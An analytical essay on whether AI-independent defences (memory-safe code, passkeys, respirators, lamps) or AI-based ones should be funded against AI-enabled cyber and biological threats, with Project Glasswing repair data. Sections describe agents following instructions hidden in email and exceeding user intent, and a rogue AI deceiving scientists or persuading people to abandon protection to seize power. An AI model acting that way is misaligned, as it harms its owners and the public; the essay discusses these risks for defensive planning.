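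These figures mostly predate Mythos Preview and describe a period when few people had the skill to find a new flaw. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon found that attackers used AI for a median of 15 documented techniques, but less than 2.5% of the malware they built with AI used uncommon techniques. If new flaws become easier to find, the figures in the first row of the table could rise, which would make memory safety more valuable.

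### Programs that do the wrong thing safely

An injection flaw lets an attacker put instructions where a program expects data. Suppose a website compresses files by inserting the filename into a text command that it passes to the operating system. A user who enters a filename, a semicolon and a second command can make the system run both commands. Writing the program in a memory-safe language does not prevent this, because the attack involves no improper memory access. The remedy is to pass the filename separately, so that the system never reads it as a command.

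Other logic flaws are mistakes in a program's rules. A password-reset page might check that a code is valid but not which account it belongs to. Anyone could then request a code for their own account and use it to take over someone else's.

Such flaws used to be hard to search for automatically. The faulty reset page does nothing that would be forbidden in all programs, so a tool needs information about what the page is for to detect the flaw.

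Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does. It found ways to gain administrator rights without logging in, to access accounts without the password or the two-factor code, and to delete data remotely. It also found a leak of a kernel address that involved no memory error, because the kernel was written to reveal the address.

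This evidence is harder to judge than the evidence on memory errors. Carlini and colleagues gave no details of the web flaws because none had been patched when they wrote, and they had no automatic test to confirm each reported flaw. But if models are as good at finding logic flaws as their report suggests, attackers can switch to those flaws as memory errors become scarcer.

### Passwords, people and suppliers

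An intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee to the computer. Stolen credentials matter more than their 13% share in the table suggests. Verizon found that intruders abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, often after getting in another way.

Cryptography and secure hardware can also block part of this route. A security key, or a passkey on a phone, holds a private key and signs a challenge from the website each time its owner logs in. The employee therefore has no password to give away, and because the browser includes the site's address in what the device signs, a signature made on a fake site is useless on the real one.

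Kutscher describes two ways attackers get around login protections. Some steal long-lived login tokens, which work in place of a password. Others phone a company's help desk to get past the extra login check, typically by pretending to be an employee with a new phone and asking for a reset.

Verizon calls this kind of deception pretexting and distinguishes it from ordinary phishing because the attacker responds to the victim as they talk. In simulated attacks, people fell for phone and text approaches about 40% more often than for emails. A help desk can refuse to reset an account until it has called the employee's manager. This is slow and annoying, but it means the attacker has to deceive the manager too.

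Misconfiguration gives intruders further openings even when the code has no flaw. In one set of cloud data, Verizon found that 37% of organisations had an administrator account with multifactor authentication switched off. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), in 83% of incidents where intruders gained extra privileges, they did so without exploiting a flaw. Companies could fix much of this with better default settings.

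Other companies played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, up from 30% a year earlier. The figure includes data stolen from a supplier, intruders who entered through a supplier's connection, and most breaches that began with a flaw in a vendor's product. Because of that last group, it overlaps heavily with the 31% for software flaws, so the two can't be added together.

Poisoned software is a small part of that 48%, but these defences work badly against it. In 2020 intruders hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The company's signature on the update was genuine. In 2024 somebody added a back door to XZ Utils, a compression library used in Linux, after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.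 Rust would not have stopped either attack, because the malicious code did what its author intended.

### Harm through permitted actions

Fraud often requires no intrusion. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI imitations of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee was allowed to make the payments, and the bank's cryptography protected them properly. Calling the finance chief on a known number or requiring a second person to approve large transfers could have exposed the fraud.

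Signatures could show that a message came from the finance chief's device, but not that the message is true, and they don't help against a persuader who isn't impersonating anyone. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, in which conversations with AI models shifted people's political opinions. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. No technical barrier stops bad arguments from reaching citizens, and few people would want a government to build one.

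An AI agent can also misuse access that its owner gave it. A company might let an agent read email, edit files and pay invoices. If the agent pursues the wrong goal, or follows an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, it can use its valid credentials to leak the files or pay the stranger. Developers have reported agents going beyond what their users intended, usually on a small scale.

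An agent's owner can limit the damage without AI by giving the agent access to one folder instead of all of them or by capping what it can spend. Human approval is practical for only some actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, checking them all takes 83 hours. If only 20 of those actions can't be undone, a person can check those 20 in ten minutes. Only software will check the other 9,980, and simple rules will miss misuse that looks like ordinary work.

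Lamps and compilers are even less able to prevent concentration of power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. A leader who already controls the government's AI doesn't have to break into it, and hardware that guards model weights does not determine who may use them. Encryption would still help opponents to organise, but the main safeguards are laws, courts and divided control over the most capable systems.

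Armies that use AI to choose targets or steer weapons are also using their own equipment as intended. Physical defences can help against particular weapons. Both sides in Ukraine have hung nets over roads to catch small drones. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so it doesn't stop drones that steer themselves. Nets catch both kinds, but they tear, and they don't stop artillery or missiles.

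### Would a capable AI get round any barrier?

Some people who worry about AI turning against humanity think biological defences are futile, because a superintelligent attacker would always find another weapon. This is the most extreme form of the substitution argument. It matters because Snyder-Beattie estimates that most existential biological risk comes from indirect routes, including an AI using biological weapons to seize power.

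In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange argues that to make a biological weapon, an AI would need DNA, equipment, a laboratory and people to work in it, as well as intelligence. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and laboratories can limit what an AI can do unsupervised. But Moulange worries that an AI could recruit scientists by deceiving them. Many people in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were working on vaccines.

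Wiblin's answer depends on how fast AI improves. If one system became vastly more capable than everyone else within weeks, it might get past any defence. If progress is gradual, a rogue AI would be only somewhat ahead of its opponents, would have limited computing power, and would risk discovery at each step. Every extra barrier would lower its chance of success and might deter it from trying.

It makes sense to plan for the gradual case, since it is the one where preparation can make a difference. Even then, defenders have to consider every route of attack. A respirator filters particles equally well whoever released them, but an AI that could not get particles past the filter might persuade people they didn't need to wear it.

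### Jobs that may need AI

Some defensive work must be done faster or in greater volume than people can manage. Suppose a company's systems record ten million events a day and an automatic rule flags one in 10,000 as suspicious. At ten minutes each, the resulting 1,000 alerts would keep 21 analysts busy full time. Most companies can't afford that, so they ignore many alerts or let software sort them.

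Attackers are also getting faster. Gangs that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another gang, which installs ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short for any analyst to respond. The drop is partly because the first gang now often installs the second gang's tools during the break-in. Intruders in Mandiant's cases still went undetected for a median of 14 days, and spies for a median of 122, so many companies would gain a lot from detecting intrusions within a day.

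Kutscher recommends detectors that flag unusual activity. These can be simple statistical programs, though more capable models should miss less. A defence without AI can make a company less dependent on these detectors. If the company keeps backups separate from its normal accounts, in storage that nobody can alter or delete for a fixed period, it loses some days of work instead of all its data when an alarm comes late. But the backups do not help with any secrets the intruders copied.

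Repairing software raises the same difficulty. Verizon found that 60 to 70% of the known-exploited flaws on organisations' systems were still open after a week, in every year it studied. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days in 2025. AI could speed up the testing and installation of patches, but it would not help with a flaw that has no patch yet. Kutscher estimates that attackers on average began using flaws seven days before the patch came out, a risk that code without such flaws avoids.

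Screening DNA orders may eventually require AI, because people who design dangerous sequences can use it too. Moulange describes an experiment in which an AI model wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the viruses worked better than natural ones, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known. Ordinary screening looks for similarity to listed pathogens, and would probably still recognise one that had been changed that little. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI could disguise known toxins well enough to get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. So conventional tools can improve, but detecting a sequence unlike anything on the list might require a model that predicts what the sequence does.

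How much AI would help with vaccine design depends on the pathogen. Better AI design could have saved very little time on Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and testing and manufacturing took most of the following year. For HIV, researchers spent four decades looking for a vaccine design that worked. AI is most likely to be essential against a pathogen like HIV, and an attacker with AI might deliberately make one.

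Masks and lamps give the designers and factories time. CEPI, an international vaccine funder, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases, each case infects 2.5 others, and generations of cases are five days apart. The table shows the new cases in the twentieth generation, 100 days later, if only physical protection slows the spread.

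| Cut in transmission | People infected by each case | New cases after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | The virus has run out of people to infect |
| 30% | 1.75 | About 7.3 million |
| 50% | 1.25 | About 8,700 |

A modest improvement in protection makes a large difference over 20 generations, so it matters whether workers have masks that fit. This is also why Snyder-Beattie puts masks and clean air before vaccines. People must have the equipment before the pandemic, while researchers can design a vaccine after they identify the pathogen. If they can't develop one, masks and lamps will only postpone most infections, unless people use them well enough, and for long enough, that each case causes fewer than one new infection on average.

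## Paying for these defences or for AI-based ones

Some defensive jobs need AI and others don't, so large funders will probably pay for both. Their advisers disagree about what to buy next, partly because they have different threats in mind.

### The case for masks and clean air

Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie gives an example of defence costing far more than attack. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A researcher later made horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, a defender can't afford a separate remedy for every pathogen.

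Physical barriers change the comparison. Snyder-Beattie imagines ten people in ten connected boxes and an attacker who infects one of them. The defender may be unable to save that person but can wall off the other nine, and no microbe can get through a wall. The resulting plan combines respirators, protected buildings, early detection and medicines. According to the interviewer, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks it could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

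That estimate covers the whole plan, so masks and clean air alone would achieve less. It is also a judgement that nobody can test. But the case for a stockpile doesn't need a number anywhere near that high. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3%. Suppose the chance is 2%, and a $1 billion American stockpile removes only a hundredth of it. The expected number of American lives saved is

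340 million × 0.02 × 0.01 = 68,000,

or about $15,000 per life. US agencies routinely accept costs of more than $10 million per life when they write safety rules. The stockpile would pass that standard even if the danger were a hundred times smaller than Snyder-Beattie believes.

Some of the cost estimates in the interview are too low. Snyder-Beattie suggests that a donor could end pandemics in Norway for $50 million. At the usual price of an elastomeric respirator, that would buy 1.25 to 2.5 million masks for a country of about 5.6 million people. Norway could equip its essential workers, but everyone else would have to stay at home or find another mask.

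### The dispute over software

According to NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, the computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue that guardrails on models and automated patching cannot by themselves counter AI-powered attacks, which can now cost less than a dollar. They say the lasting solution is for developers to build software from the start with memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification.

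A simple calculation supports them. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 10,000 succeeds, a break-in costs the attacker $10,000 on average. If patching makes success ten times rarer, the average rises to $100,000, which a gang might still pay to get into a bank. If the type of flaw is eliminated, no amount of spending on attempts of that kind will get the attacker in. However, "from the start" describes new software, and the expensive decisions concern existing software.

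Anthropic is more hopeful about AI-led repair. Its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, predicts that models like Mythos Preview will eventually let developers catch flaws before release, making software far more secure. Until then, attackers have an opening because models find flaws faster than people repair them. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS also expects AI to transform American cyber defence, but only if government and industry deploy it quickly and deliberately.

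Anthropic sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. But its advice for the transition includes measures that need no AI, such as multifactor authentication and safer default settings, because they help even when a patch arrives late. Cappos and Johnson object only to relying on patching alone. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much AI-led repair can achieve, and Project Glasswing now provides seven months of evidence on that question.

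### What Project Glasswing has repaired

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software and keeps a ledger of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The May figures for reports and patches below come from a copy of the dashboard's text at Openwall. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and its ledger.

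| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | No figure |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The lowest count of repairs has received the most attention. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. On those figures, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported.

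Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's own total is higher because its dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since released a patch for, while VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the status in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms how the dashboard counts. The dashboard is probably the better measure of repair, and it puts the share at 12%, with 208 new patches since September instead of 15.

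Even on the dashboard's count, repair is far behind discovery. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three flaws a day, or 532 in total. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 still outstanding. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and many are too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

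Repair is slow because most of the steps need a person. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to confirm the problem and design a patch that doesn't break anything else. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

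Anthropic uses six outside security firms for the first round of checking. By November they had reviewed 17% of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had reached maintainers through this process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

In October, Anthropic tried to bypass the queue by offering open-source projects free scans, with reports that no person has reviewed first (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The service is meant for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed (*OSS Scanner*, 2026).

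This transfers the checking to maintainers without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the first 34 Stenberg examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity found that, among flaws with ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

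Paid staff who repair their own company's code work much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its older models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, or 30 times the open-source rate, though many companies contributed and some of the flaws may have been easier to fix. Glasswing's partners have also repaired flaws in their own products, but the dashboard leaves out those repairs. The shortage is therefore of people with the time and authority to change a particular open-source program.

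Money can relieve that shortage. If each outstanding report took two days of paid work, the 4,458 would take about 41 person-years and cost about $10 million at $250,000 per person-year. Working through all 37,966 possible flaws at the same rate would cost about $86 million. Some projects have only one person who knows the code well, so the work would still take time.

### Repairing old code or replacing it

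That $86 million is close to the $100 million that IFP wants for its Rust translations. The dashboard lists about 95 flaws with public entries in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Roughly two-thirds are memory errors, nearly all of which safe Rust would have prevented. Memory errors are overrepresented because Anthropic's researchers deliberately looked for them. The other third includes flaws that allow forged certificates and login bypasses, and a faithful translation would copy these flaws into the new program.

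Migration also prevents memory errors that nobody has found yet, but it takes years. Android's large fall in memory-safety flaws took about five. Suppose that repair prevents a share *a* of the harm from the beginning, for as long as somebody pays for it. Migration prevents a larger share *b*, but only after *D* years. Over *T* years, repair prevents *aT* years' worth of harm and migration prevents *b*(*T* − *D*). If they cost the same, they are equally good when

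*T* = *bD* / (*b* − *a*).

If repair prevents 30% of the harm and migration prevents 60% after five years, migration is the better purchase for anyone planning more than ten years ahead. If AI translation cuts the delay to two years, that threshold falls to four years. The percentages are invented, but the formula shows why shortening a migration is so valuable. It leaves out that a maintainer with hundreds of unread bug reports has little time to review a translation. Paying maintainers would help with both tasks.

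### How far AI advances while defences arrive

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The table divides deployment times by that doubling time.

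| Deployment | Time needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Bun, up to a stable release | 109 days | 1.0 |
| Installing ten million lamps | 2.2 years | 7.4 |
| Buying 30 million elastomeric respirators | 2.5 years | 8.3 |
| Patching the outstanding Glasswing reports at the recent rate | 3.8 years | 12.5 |
| Reaching the US federal deadline for key exchange | 4.1 years | 13.6 |
| Cutting Android's memory-safety flaws by 84% | 5 years | 16.7 |
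| Switching languages in Google's simulation | 10 years | 33.3 |

The estimate for lamps assumes that 5,000 full-time electricians need two hours per lamp, and it leaves out manufacturing time. The respirator row uses Snyder-Beattie's proposed two-and-a-half-year crash programme, which would require 12 million respirators a year, about two to seven times as many as Americans buy now.

The time horizon would double 8.3 times in two and a half years, growing by a factor of about 320. The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so their successors would reach about 8,700 hours, more than four years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The trend also doesn't measure how well a model could guide someone through laboratory work, which matters more for biological attacks.

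A slow rollout leaves people unprotected in the meantime, but it doesn't make a respirator obsolete. A mask with a ten-year shelf life would last through 33 doublings and need only new filters, while an AI intrusion detector would need regular updates. But a software company can send an improved detector to all its customers in a day, while a factory cannot double its output of masks every few months.

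Better AI may also shorten some of these times. Translation has already become much faster, and work on Glasswing's backlog could speed up too if models wrote patches that maintainers trusted. AI will probably speed up electricians and mask factories much less.

### Why so few people pay for protection

A landlord who installs lamps gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the lamps cost $10,000 and prevent $20,000 of illness and lost work. The landlord gains $2,000, the tenants gain $6,000, and the other $12,000 goes to people the tenants would have infected elsewhere. Even if the tenants paid their full $6,000 gain in higher rent, the landlord would lose $2,000, and so has no financial reason to buy the lamps.

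Open-source software has the same problem. If securing a library costs $1 million and saves each of 1,000 companies $10,000, the work is worth $10 million in total. But no single company would pay for it, and each can hope that another will.

Stockpiles also look wasteful in most years. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has a 50% chance of occurring within 25 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of one during a four-year term of office is about 10%, so a minister who buys respirators will probably leave office before anyone needs them, and might have to justify the cost of storing them.

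Respirators that last ten years have about a 24% chance of being useful in such a pandemic before they expire. A $900 million stockpile would still pay for itself if it prevented $3.7 billion of damage when the pandemic came. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, so the stockpile would need to prevent about 0.023% of a similar loss.

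Companies can sell AI-based detection more easily because the customer gets most of the protection and can see the benefit in a weekly list of blocked attacks. Commercial buyers will therefore pay for much of it without help from a foundation. They have less reason to pay for AI that repairs free software, because that work is as much a public good as the lamps.

### Who pays now

Announcements of funding often mix promises with spending. The table keeps them apart.

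| Funder | Promised, planned or budgeted | Already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme | Hundreds of millions of dollars more | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience | No figure for resilience |
| US national stockpile | About $980 million for the 2024 budget year | Roughly $7.5–15 million on elastomerics in 2021 |
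| DARPA's TRACTOR programme | $5 million for one of six teams | No figure |

Little of the Coefficient Giving money has gone to masks and lamps. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that most of the biosecurity budget goes to prevention, such as screening DNA orders and keeping AI models from explaining how to make weapons. That might change, because physical defences could absorb much more money than they get now.

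The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the AI company, has the largest commitment. Its chair, Taylor, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (early 2026) that it expects to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes. One is AI resilience, which has biosecurity as one of its three initial areas. Taylor does not say how the money will be divided. If it were split equally among the programmes, and then among the areas within AI resilience, biosecurity would get about $83 million, enough for two to four million elastomeric respirators at the usual price. But the foundation could spend all the biosecurity money on detection, with or without AI.

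The national stockpile's budget has to cover medicines and vaccines as well as masks. The figure for elastomeric respirators is an estimate based on the 375,000 bought for the stockpile and their usual price.

### When each is the better purchase

Funders should prefer a defence that does not depend on AI when it works against many different attacks and nobody else will pay for it. Respirators for essential workers meet both conditions, and a funder can buy them in batches, starting with the workers who keep power stations and mask factories running. Each batch protects people as soon as it reaches them, so buying them makes sense even for a funder who expects the greatest danger within two years.

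Lamps are a less certain purchase, because nobody yet knows how many infections they prevent. Even at $200 each, ten million lamps would cost $2 billion before installation. A $20 million trial would cost 1% of that and could show whether the lamps were worth buying. A funder should pay for the trial first, unless a pandemic has already begun.

AI-based defence is the better purchase when people cannot keep up with the speed or volume of the work, or when the attacker uses permitted actions that no barrier blocks. It is also the best option for exposed old code that nobody can replace in time. However, it only helps if somebody can act on the results. While 21 reports arrive each day and maintainers patch three, another scan of open-source code is worth little unless it finds something serious enough to patch first. The next million dollars would do more good paying the people who write and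 review the patches.

For software that will stay in use for a decade, a funder should pay for migration as well, starting with components that handle data from strangers. AI translation makes that affordable, provided the budget covers people to test and maintain the translated code. The case for public money is weakest where the owner gets much of the benefit. A bank can pay for its own hardware security modules, and an AI company can pay to guard its own model weights.
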